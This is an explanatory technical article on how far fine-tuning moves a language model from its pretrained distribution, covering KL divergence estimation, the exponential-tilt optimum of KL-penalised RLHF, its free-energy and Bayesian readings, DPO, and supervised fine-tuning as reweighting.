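# How far fine-tuning moves a language model from its pretrained distribution

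## What is the reference distribution, and how is distance from it measured?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers build one in two phases. Pretraining fits the network to an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, trains the network further on example answers or scores until it behaves like an assistant or reliably solves mathematics problems.

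Fine-tuning changes the probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to responses. A response that the pretrained model would have produced once in a thousand attempts may become the usual one, and another may almost disappear. One body of theory describes fine-tuning as reweighting the pretrained distribution towards responses that score well, with an equation that has the same form as the one for free energy in physics. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use that equation to argue that an update which stays close to the starting model mainly makes existing behaviour more frequent and adds little to the range of behaviour the model can produce. Testing such a claim requires a reference distribution and a way to measure distance from it.

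### The model as a distribution over responses

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random in those proportions, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and so on until a special end token comes up. The probability of a complete response y is the product of the steps:

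π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(end|x, y)

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities and the probability of stopping after the last token. If a reply has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and the model then stops with probability 0.9, the reply has probability 0.09. Every finite string gets a probability this way, and these probabilities sum to one as long as the model always stops eventually. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines a language model as a distribution over strings. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) does the same and leaves individual tokens out of its argument. Both views are needed because theory mostly concerns whole responses, while much of the measuring is done token by token.

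Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in text that comes largely from the web. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated facts about governors, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

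Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to assign a higher probability to each token of example responses. It teaches the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on responses it generates. People first compare pairs or small sets of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same loop but replaces the reward model's score with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

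### Which model is the reference?

The reference distribution, π0, is whatever model the developer measures distance from. In RLHF, this is usually not the pretrained model.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted a penalty at each token for departing from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model rather than GPT-3. Even with this penalty, early runs did worse than GPT-3 on several public language benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, so the team added a term to the objective that rewards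 the model for giving high probability to pretraining text.

According to Lambert, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Li and Liu instead use the base model as the reference in their theory. When training has several stages, "the model before fine-tuning" could mean any of several checkpoints. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, for example, went through supervised training, reinforcement learning, a second supervised stage on roughly 800,000 samples, and then more reinforcement learning.

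Distance can be measured from any reference, but a claim about distance from pretraining needs the pretrained model as the reference, because SFT can move the model a long way before the penalty applies. *PriFT* (2026), a paper on improving SFT, reports that the model's predictions drift rapidly from the pretrained distribution during SFT. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the demonstrations because the later passes improved human ratings, even though the validation loss showed overfitting after the first. If the reference is the SFT model, the policy (the usual name for the model under training, π) can therefore be very close to its reference and still be far from the pretrained model.

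### KL divergence, in both directions

The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π0(y)], summed over all responses y

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each response is under the policy as under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. One nat means that the policy's own responses are, in the geometric mean, e ≈ 2.72 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Lambert points out that people say "KL distance" for convenience, although it is not formally a distance. For example, its value can change when the two distributions are swapped.

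KL(π‖π0) averages over the policy's responses and so penalizes new behaviour more heavily, while KL(π0‖π) averages over the reference's responses and penalizes lost behaviour more heavily. Suppose the reference curses in 1% of its responses, and the policy is the reference with a filter that discards those responses and redraws, keeping the rest in their old proportions. Korbak and colleagues use a filter of this sort as an example of a target distribution. KL(π‖π0) is then −log 0.99, or only 0.01 nats, but KL(π0‖π) is infinite because the reference sometimes produces text that has zero probability under the policy. Now suppose the policy does something in half of its responses that the reference does in one in a thousand. If everything else keeps its proportions, KL(π‖π0) is 2.8 nats and KL(π0‖π) is only 0.7.

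The penalty in RLHF is KL(π‖π0), where the model being trained is the first argument. In ordinary supervised training the model is the second argument, since Korbak and colleagues describe that training as minimising the KL from the distribution of the training examples to the model. Authors call one direction "forward" and the other "reverse", but they assign the names according to which distribution they regard as the target, so writing out the formula avoids ambiguity.

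The definition also shows how distance from the SFT model relates to distance from the base model. For any response, log(π/base) equals log(π/SFT) plus log(SFT/base). Averaging over the policy's responses gives

KL(π‖base) = KL(π‖SFT) + average over π of log(SFT/base)

The last term differs from the KL between the SFT model and the base model because it averages over the policy's responses instead of the SFT model's. It can be larger or smaller than that KL, and it can even be negative if reinforcement learning moves the policy back towards text that is more probable under the base model than under the SFT model. Adding up the distances that a developer reports for each stage therefore does not give the distance from pretraining.

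### Tokens, totals and samples

Since the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum. KL inherits this. Amini and colleagues take the exact statement from earlier work:

KL(π‖π0) = average over y drawn from π of Σₜ KL(π(·|y₍<t₎) ‖ π0(·|y₍<t₎))

Here y₍<t₎ is the response before token t, and each term on the right compares two next-token distributions after the same opening text. This equation is the chain rule for KL, and the opening text has to be sampled from the policy.

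Small shifts add up quickly over many tokens. An average of 0.02 nats per token means that the policy's chosen token is typically about 2% more likely than it was under the reference, which no reader would notice. Over 1,000 tokens the total is 20 nats, so a typical response from the policy is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times more likely under the policy than under the reference. How the shift is spread across tokens can't be determined from the total and has to be measured for each model. Twenty nats could be a faint change of style at every token, or four tokens at 5 nats each and no change anywhere else.

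No one can compute the sum over all responses, because there are infinitely many of them. The simplest way to estimate it is to sample responses from the policy and average log π(y) − log π0(y) over them. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and with few samples it can be negative even though the true value can't. Amini and colleagues improve on it with the chain rule. At every position of a sampled response, they compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, then add up the results. This estimate is never negative, never has higher variance than the simple one, and needs no extra runs of the model.

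They tested the estimators on a GPT-2 they had trained to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. Their reference model was a GPT-2 already fine-tuned on film reviews in general. The simple average put the distance at 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when each estimate used one response per prompt. Computing each token's term exactly gave the same 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11. A third estimator, which John Schulman proposed in 2020 and many training libraries use, adds π0/π − 1 to each log ratio. In theory, this keeps the average correct and prevents negative values, but in the experiment it gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The problem was occasional responses, often negative reviews, that had been far more likely before training than after, which made π0/π very large.

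All of these methods need responses sampled from the right model. According to PyTorch's documentation for Schulman's estimator, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result is unbiased only when the tokens are sampled from the distribution that comes first in the KL. If the tokens come from any other source, such as a fixed set of human answers, the estimator still returns a non-negative number, but that number doesn't estimate the KL in either direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) addresses the further problem of which estimator to use inside a training loss.

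Some studies report the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL. It is half of KL(π‖M) plus half of KL(π0‖M), where M is the average of the two distributions. It is the same in either order and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) uses it to compare base and RLVR models at each token of responses that the RLVR model wrote. The team chose it partly because sampling software often cuts off the least likely tokens and gives them probability zero, which can make KL infinite or undefined, while Jensen–Shannon stays finite.

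Distances of 0.02, 20 and 0.5 from three different papers aren't enough to rank the models. The 0.02 may be an average KL per token and the 20 a total per response, and converting between them requires the response length. If two models have the same average per token but one writes responses three times as long, its total is three times as large. The 0.5 may be a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't be converted to KL. For a slight shift it is about a quarter of the KL, but it levels off near its maximum of 0.693 nats as the shift grows. If the policy gives a token probability 1 and the reference gave it 0.001, KL(π‖π0) at that position is 6.9 nats and the Jensen–Shannon value is 0.689. If the reference gave it 0.000001, the KL doubles to 13.8 but the Jensen–Shannon value rises only to 0.693. Token-level Jensen–Shannon values also can't be added to get the value for a response, since a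 thousand tokens at 0.01 each would total 10, far above the maximum.

### What a nat can do

A figure such as 6.76 nats means little on its own. It helps to ask how far a single event could have moved at that distance. An event here is any yes-or-no property of a response: it is in French, it contains a correct proof, it opens with an apology. Let the event have probability P under the policy and Q under the reference, and split the sum in the definition of KL into responses with the property and responses without it. The sum rearranges into

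KL(π‖π0) = P log(P/Q) + (1−P) log[(1−P)/(1−Q)] + remainder

The remainder is P times the KL between the two models among responses with the property, plus 1−P times the KL among responses without it. Neither part can be negative, so KL(π‖π0) is at least the sum of the first two terms, which is the KL between the two models' probabilities of producing a response with the property. KL(π‖π0) equals this minimum when training changes how often responses have the property but not the relative probabilities of responses within each group.

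| Probability under the reference | Least KL(π‖π0) to reach 1% | to reach 50% | to reach certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 0.01 nats | 2.8 nats | 6.9 nats |
| one in a million | 0.08 nats | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |
| one in a billion | 0.15 nats | 9.7 nats | 20.7 nats |

The right-hand column is −log Q, so each factor of a thousand in rarity adds only 6.9 nats. Raising a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one half takes 6.2 nats, less than Amini and colleagues measured between two versions of GPT-2 that differed in how positive their film reviews were. The left-hand column is more worrying, because it shows that a behaviour can become ten thousand times more common, rising from one in a million to one in a hundred, with a KL of less than a tenth of a nat. A small KL rules out a rare behaviour becoming the norm, but the behaviour can still start to appear in ordinary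 use.

The bound gives the least KL divergence that a known change requires, but the KL divergence alone doesn't show what changed. A model that has moved 20 nats from the reference could have made a one-in-400-million event certain, or it could have changed only its phrasing.

Whether anybody would have seen the rare behaviour before training is a question about sampling. If a response has probability p, one draw misses it with probability 1−p, and N independent draws all miss it with probability (1−p)ᴺ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

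1 − (1−p)ᴺ

If a response has a probability p of one in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once is 0.1% in a thousand draws, 63% in a million, and 95% in about three million. In practice, p should be the probability of a whole class of responses, such as all correct solutions, because any particular text of a thousand tokens is extremely improbable. Li and Liu note that language models give some probability to a vast range of token sequences, so "possible under the reference" excludes too little to be useful. They look instead at what turns up within a finite budget of samples and search. If the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens, p may be exactly zero, and no number of draws will produce such a response.

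KL also depends on the prompts, because each prompt has its own distribution over responses and researchers report an average over the prompts they chose. For example, if a model matches its reference exactly on 99 of 100 prompts, and on the other always gives a response that the reference gives once in a million samples, its average KL is 0.14 nats. If the test set left out that prompt, the average would be zero.

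KL doesn't measure whether a change matters. Suppose the reference model, when asked whether two medicines are safe together, answers yes half the time and no half the time. Training it to always answer yes gives a KL of 0.7 nats, whether or not the medicines are safe together. Training it to begin every answer with "Certainly!", which Lambert lists among the signs of over-optimisation in early chat models, gives a KL of 4.6 nats if the reference began 1% of its answers that way.

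## Why does a KL penalty make the optimum a reweighted reference?

RLHF weighs the reward that a policy earns against its KL divergence from the reference. For each prompt, the training algorithm tries to maximise

J(π) = average of r(y) over π − β × KL(π‖π0)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and β, the KL coefficient, is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference. At β = 0.1, a policy one nat from the reference scores higher than the reference only if its average reward is more than 0.1 higher.

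This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy is an exponential tilt of the reference policy π0. Each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divided by the partition function Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the tilt follows from the objective alone, so it doesn't depend on the training algorithm.

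### Completing the KL

The proof resembles completing the square in school algebra. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a short version. KL(π‖π0) is itself an average over π, so both terms of the objective fit under one sum:

J(π) = β × Σ π(y) × [r(y)/β − log(π(y)/π0(y))]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket equals log[π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]. By the definition of the tilt, π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) is Z × π*(y). Substituting that gives

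J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

Z depends on the reference, the reward and β but not on π, so training can change only the second term. That term is zero when π equals π* and otherwise lowers the score by exactly β × KL(π‖π*). The tilt π* is therefore the only maximiser, and its score is β log Z. Among policies with the same average reward, π* also has the smallest KL(π‖π0), because one with a smaller KL would score higher than π*.

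The proof assumes π can be any distribution. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt and may be unable to match π* on all of them. The shortfall identity still holds, so the best policy the network can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*), averaged over prompts. The proof also requires Z to be finite, which is true whenever rewards have an upper limit. Because π* is π0 multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, a response with zero probability under π0 also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward.

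### Three answers to one question

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a mathematics question. The reference model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, the correct answer without working 9% of the time, and the correct answer with full working 1% of the time. The rewards for these responses are 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

At β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.074, which add up to Z = 1.219. Dividing each product by Z gives the second row of the table. At β = 0.25, the factors are 1, 55 and 2,981.

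| β | Wrong | Correct, no working | Correct, full working | Average reward | KL(π*‖π0) in nats | Score J(π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.444 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 3.67 | 0.89 |

The shortfall identity gives how far any other policy scores below the optimum. A policy that always shows full working has an average reward of 2 and is 4.6 nats from the reference. At β = 1 it scores −2.61, far below the reference, which scores 0.11. At β = 0.25 it scores 0.85 and the optimum scores 0.89, a gap of only 0.04 even though the policy never gives the other two responses. KL in this direction penalises lost behaviour lightly, so with a small β a policy can give up most of the variety that π* retains and still score almost as well as π*.

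### When a rare response overtakes a common one

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z. Li and Liu write the result in log-odds form:

log[π*(a)/π*(b)] = log[π0(a)/π0(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

A rare response a overtakes a common response b when its reward advantage divided by β exceeds log[π0(b)/π0(a)]. In the example, full working starts out 90 times less likely than the wrong answer, and log 90 is 4.5. Its reward advantage is 2, so it overtakes the wrong answer when β falls below 2/4.5, or 0.444. Full working passes the correct answer without working slightly earlier, at β = 0.455, and the correct answer without working passes the wrong answer at 0.434. Lowering β by about 0.02 therefore reverses the whole ranking. Li and Liu use the condition to explain why reward training can produce seemingly sudden changes in behaviour. The probabilities change smoothly,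 but someone who looks only at the model's most likely answer would see a jump.

Two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference, however small β is. In RLVR, every correct response gets a reward of 1 and every incorrect one gets 0, so the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β) without changing the relative probabilities of the correct responses. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would solve it half the time at β = 0.145. Its KL divergence from the reference would then be 2.8 nats, the minimum for that success rate. Tan and Hong show that, if training moves along a path of these reweighted distributions, the remaining distance to the optimum depends only on the current and target success rates.

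The same reweighting applies when the reward is wrong. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a reference that gives bad responses with a small total probability ε, and a reward that wrongly scores them above the good response by a margin γ. Bad responses become the majority at the optimum once γ/β exceeds log[(1−ε)/ε]. With ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and β = 0.1, their share rises from 0.1% in the reference to 96% at the optimum. A developer who checked this reward on samples from the reference would find it correct about 999 times in 1,000.

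### The same equation as free energy

In physics, a system at temperature T settles into the distribution that minimises its free energy, F = E − TS. E is the average energy, and S is the entropy, which measures how widely the system spreads over its possible states. At the minimum, a state with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. Reversing the sign of the RLHF objective gives a quantity of the same form:

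F(π) = average of −r(y) over π + β × KL(π‖π0)

If the reference gives each of N responses the same probability, KL(π‖π0) is log N − S, where S is the entropy of π. The penalty is then −βS plus a constant, so F is E − TS with T = β, up to a constant. Real references are far from uniform, and they act like the density of states in physics, which counts the number of states at each energy. An energy level with many states can hold most of the probability even though each state is unfavourable. Similarly, the wrong answer remains more likely at β = 1 because the reference gives it so much probability.

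| Physics | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Energy of a state | −r(y) |
| Temperature | β |
| Density of states | π0 |
| Boltzmann distribution | π* |
| Minimum free energy | −β log Z |

In the example, the minimum is −0.20 at β = 1 and −0.89 at β = 0.25. When the temperature β is high, the policy stays close to the reference. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest reward.

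Li and Liu write that β corresponds to the inverse of the temperature, but their solution contains exp(−E/β) where the Boltzmann distribution has exp(−E/T), so β is the temperature itself. The slip is easy to make because physicists normally use β for inverse temperature. Some machine-learning papers also use it that way. Dandapanthula and colleagues write the penalty as KL/β and the tilt as exp(βr), so a large β in their paper means a large departure from the reference. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, also put 1/β in front of the KL. Their objective penalises differences between the average features of generated and real text instead of using a fixed reward. With a KL penalty its optimum is still an exponential tilt, though they did not use that penalty in their experiments.

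The temperature β also differs from the sampling temperature that many chat interfaces offer. That setting sharpens or flattens the model's token probabilities without using a reward.

As 1/β grows, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under π*, much as a material's heat capacity depends on fluctuations in its energy. In the example, the variance is 0.34 at β = 1, 0.68 at the crossover and 0.20 at β = 0.25, so the policy changes fastest where the old and new favourites are equally likely. Li and Liu limit the analogy to the form of the objective and its optimum, and they do not assume that training reaches thermodynamic equilibrium.

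### From control theory to language models

The penalty came to language models from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied this idea, which they credit to Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and their co-workers, to networks that generate melodies and molecules. For melodies, they trained a network to predict the next note, froze a copy of it as the prior, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory. The rules only partly describe good music, and a network trained only on melodies tended to produce music without a clear structure. Melodies from the network trained with both the rules and the prior were rated higher than the original network's.

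A simpler method than KL control adds log π0(y) to the scaled reward and maximises the total. Its optimum is deterministic, putting all probability on the response with the highest total. In the mathematics example at β = 1, the totals are −0.1 for the wrong answer, −1.4 for the correct answer without working and −2.6 for full working, so the best policy gives the wrong answer every time. The KL penalty also includes the term −log π(y), which prevents this collapse onto a single response by rewarding the policy for spreading its probability across responses.

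Jaques and colleagues also apply the tilt one token at a time. In one of their algorithms, each token's probability is its prior probability multiplied by exp(G) and rescaled, where G accounts for all the reward that may still follow. Suppose the wrong answer in the example begins with "15" and both correct ones begin with "12". At β = 0.25, the tilt raises the probability of starting with "12" from 10% to 97%, and the probability of then showing the working from 10% to 86%. The model gets no reward when it writes "12", but the token becomes more likely because of the responses it leads to.

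In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the penalty with GPT-2 and a reward model trained on human choices among four continuations. They wanted it to encourage varied output and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks it was also part of the goal, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

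Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses. This makes β easier to interpret, because the formula depends only on the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Values of β from different papers are comparable only if the rewards have the same scale. Even after rescaling, runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of KL(π‖π0). The formula gives one optimum for each β, so these runs can't all have reached it. Because of this variation, in some experiments they adjusted β by up to 2% at each training step to hold the KL at a chosen target.

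### The tilt as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues first point out that, without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. In the example, it always shows full working. They stress that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the expected reward. They cite reports of less fluent and less diverse output in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation as signs of the collapse in practice.

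With the penalty, the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' theorem. The reference π0 is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and dividing their product by its total, Z, gives the posterior. The likelihood can only be a probability if every reward is zero or negative. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures this and doesn't change π*. The three rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and the likelihoods at β = 1 are 0.14, 0.37 and 1.

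Under this reading, we can in principle sample from the optimum π* without training the model, given enough draws from the reference. We draw a response from the reference and keep it with a probability equal to its likelihood. Otherwise, we discard it and draw again. The kept responses follow π* exactly. This filter keeps about one draw in six at β = 1 and about one in 84 at β = 0.25. Training builds the filter's effect into the weights, so one draw is enough.

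When statisticians can't compute a posterior, they often search a manageable family of distributions for the one closest to it, which is called variational inference. Korbak and colleagues show that RLHF does the same, since maximising J(π) is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π*). They therefore distinguish between choosing a target distribution that does not capture what people want and choosing a good target but failing to reach it, two failures that need different remedies.

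They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without a divergence to minimise, reinforcement learning leads to collapse. Generative distributional control works about as well as RLHF by minimising KL(π*‖π), which is not a reinforcement learning objective. The comparison suggests that a target distribution matters more than a reward to maximise. For RLHF itself, though, the two descriptions share the same objective and optimum, so choosing between them does not change the trained model.

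The word "posterior" also needs some care, because in RLHF the likelihood depends on β, which the developer chooses. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the evidence and a model of how it arose determine the likelihood. Halving β squares the likelihood, as if the same evidence had arrived twice, and going from β = 1 to β = 0.25 counts the evidence four times. Resetting the reference to the fully trained model and training again at the same β has the same effect as halving β. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

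### Reading a reward off a policy

The formula also works backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take its logarithm and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π0(y)] + β log Z

In the example at β = 1, the first term is −0.20, 0.80 and 1.80, which are the original rewards minus β log Z (0.20). Like the KL, Z is a sum over too many responses to compute exactly. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so β log Z cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's.

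Modelling preference data requires only differences in reward. The standard Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers response a to response b at 1/(1 + exp[r(b) − r(a)]). With a reward gap of 2, people would choose full working over the wrong answer 88% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues replace each reward with β log(π/π0) and train the language model directly to predict which response people chose. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than RLHF and matched or improved on it in summarisation and dialogue.

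By the same inversion, any fine-tuned model π that gives positive probability to the same responses as its reference π0 is the exact optimum for the reward β log(π/π0). Li and Liu obtain an energy for supervised fine-tuning in this way. The free-energy account's description of a fine-tuned model as a reweighted reference is therefore almost always true, but it reveals little about how the model came about. The description becomes testable when the reward has an independent source, such as a reward model or an answer checker, because researchers can then compare the trained policy with the reference reweighted by that reward.

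### Is the penalty only an optimisation aid?

In an online discussion of the Bayesian argument, some alignment researchers objected that the penalty is a convenience. They thought a model should usually give the response that looks best, and a developer who wants variety should build it into the reward. They saw no special value in staying close to web text, but found the penalty useful because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. One participant added that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm, already limits how fast the policy changes, so a developer who tunes it well could drop the penalty.

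Others replied that developers may never have a reward accurate enough to maximise outright, so staying close to existing text would remain a safeguard. They also wanted the trained model to be a conditioned version of the original, so that it would still be a predictor of text. Another reply was that the answer depends on the model's purpose. A system that acts in the world needs the best action, while one that answers questions from human knowledge may benefit from staying close to the text that records that knowledge.

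The derivation can't settle this dispute, because it starts from an objective that already includes the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues had both kinds of reasons, since the penalty protected their reward model and defined part of the task. Dropping the penalty changes what theory can predict. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the objective then has many optima, and the final policy depends on the algorithm and on when the developer stops the run.

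## Is supervised fine-tuning also a reweighting?

SFT has no reward to put into the formula for the tilt. The training algorithm takes example responses, which people or other models have written, and reduces the average of −log π(y) over them. If p_demo is the distribution that the examples come from, this loss splits into two parts:

average of −log π(y) over p_demo = KL(p_demo‖π) + H(p_demo)

H(p_demo) is the entropy of the demonstrations. Training can't change it, so reducing the loss means reducing KL(p_demo‖π), which reaches zero when the model matches the demonstrations exactly.

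The SFT loss doesn't include the reference model π0. With enough data, capacity and training, two very different base models would reach the same distribution, whereas the RLHF optimum always contains π0 as a factor. The base model still affects the result of SFT because training starts from it and stops after a limited number of steps. A developer can also add a penalty for moving away from the base model.

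The starting point matters a great deal when a dataset has only one response per prompt, as many do. If p_demo is the literal dataset, it gives that response probability 1, and the exact optimum is a model that reproduces its training set. Developers want the model to approach the broader distribution the examples represent, and pretraining has to supply whatever the examples leave out. Li and Liu allow p_demo to mean either the literal dataset or this idealised distribution. The idealised distribution is more useful for comparing SFT with a tilt.

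The initial loss roughly limits how far SFT could move the model. Before any update, π equals π0, so the loss per demonstration is KL(p_demo‖π0) + H(p_demo). Entropy can't be negative, so the KL is at most the loss. If the demonstrations have 500 tokens each and the loss starts at 0.8 nats per token, the demonstration distribution is at most 400 nats from the reference.

### An energy for any set of demonstrations

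Li and Liu connect SFT to the free-energy formula with the same inversion that DPO uses to read a reward off a policy. Setting Z = 1 by convention, they get the energy that makes the tilt equal to p_demo:

E(y) = −β log[p_demo(y)/π0(y)]

For the earlier mathematics question, suppose the demonstrators show full working 80% of the time, give the correct answer without working 19% of the time, and make a mistake 1% of the time.

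| Response | Reference | Demonstrations | Energy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| Correct, no working | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.75 |
| Correct, full working | 0.01 | 0.80 | −4.38 |

Multiplying each reference probability by exp(−E) gives the demonstration probabilities, which are 3.6 nats from the reference. In RLHF, β controls how far the policy moves, but here it has no effect, because doubling β doubles every energy and leaves the ratio E/β unchanged.

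Li and Liu caution that SFT never constructs this energy. The same construction would work if the demonstrations were sonnets or random digits, so saying that SFT reweights the base model rules out almost no outcome of training.

As the reference probability π0(y) approaches zero while p_demo(y) stays positive, the ratio grows without limit and the energy goes to minus infinity. Li and Liu call the energy "extremely large" there, but only its magnitude is large, because low energy marks the favoured responses in their convention. The energy is plus infinity for a response that the reference sometimes gives but the demonstrators never give.

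Their conclusion that reweighting breaks down at π0 = 0 still holds after the correction, but real models rarely assign a response zero probability. If the demonstrators always give one response whose reference probability is 10⁻³⁰, its energy is still finite (−69 at β = 1). The formula therefore doesn't mark a practical boundary between bringing out old behaviour and creating new behaviour. SFT can train on such a response directly, while reinforcement learning would have to sample it first.

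### What would make the claim testable?

Fixing the energy in advance is one way to make the claim testable. Suppose the energy has to be minus the reward from the earlier example, which was 0 for the wrong answer, 1 for the bare answer and 2 for full working. The energies would then have to fall in equal steps across the three answers. In the table they fall by 5.25 and then by 3.63, so no value of β turns the reference into these demonstrations, though other data could have passed this test.

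The claim is also informative when the update is small. If training changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, then log π(y) − log π0(y) is approximately Δθ · ∇log π0(y), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The new model is then roughly a tilt of the reference, and its energy can't be arbitrary, because the same Δθ determines the energy of every response to every prompt.

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, work out how much KL divergence such an update causes on prompts where the developer wants the model's behaviour to stay the same:

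KL(π0‖π) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sensitive the reference's probabilities are to changes in the weights. Doubling a small update quadruples the KL. Two updates of equal length can also have very different effects, because some directions in weight space barely change the output on those prompts. Jung and colleagues use this to choose SFT examples that improve a target skill as much as possible while keeping the KL under a set limit.

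They also show that the average increase in the probability of any set of unwanted responses is at most √(KL(π0‖π)/2). A KL of 0.02 nats therefore allows an average increase of up to 10 percentage points. The bound is uninformative at 2 nats, where it reaches 100 points.

### Training on filtered samples

SFT has a much closer link to reweighting when the examples come from the reference itself. Suppose a developer samples responses from the reference, keeps those that pass a check, and trains on them. If a fraction s of the samples pass, the demonstration distribution is π0(y)/s for passing responses and zero for the rest. Every passing response becomes 1/s times as likely, so

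KL(p_demo‖π0) = log(1/s)

A pass rate of 5% gives a divergence of 3.0 nats, the minimum for a policy that always passes. The filtered distribution is also the limit of the RLVR optimum as β approaches zero. Li and Liu therefore argue that reinforcement learning should be compared with SFT on samples that a reward or a verifier has selected. Ordinary demonstrations may contain none of the rare successes that reinforcement learning finds, so a comparison with them does not separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data.

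The match is exact only with unlimited samples. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time and the developer draws 16 samples, there is an 85% chance that none passes and the problem contributes nothing to training. Easy problems then supply most of the examples.

Developers can also weight samples by their reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that this targets a distribution proportional to the sampling distribution times the reward, and that ordinary SFT is the special case where every reward is 1 and the data source is fixed. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in the mathematics example, the target distribution is 82% bare answers and 18% full working, because doubling the weight of full working doesn't make up for its low starting probability.

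Weighting each sample by exp(r/β) makes SFT target the tilt π* itself. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this equivalence to turn KL-penalised reinforcement learning into weighted SFT. However, a few samples can carry most of the weight. At β = 0.25, full working makes up 1% of the draws in the example but 84% of the total weight. A set of 100 draws has a 37% chance of containing no full working, in which case SFT would move towards a distribution that gives the bare answer about 85% of the time.

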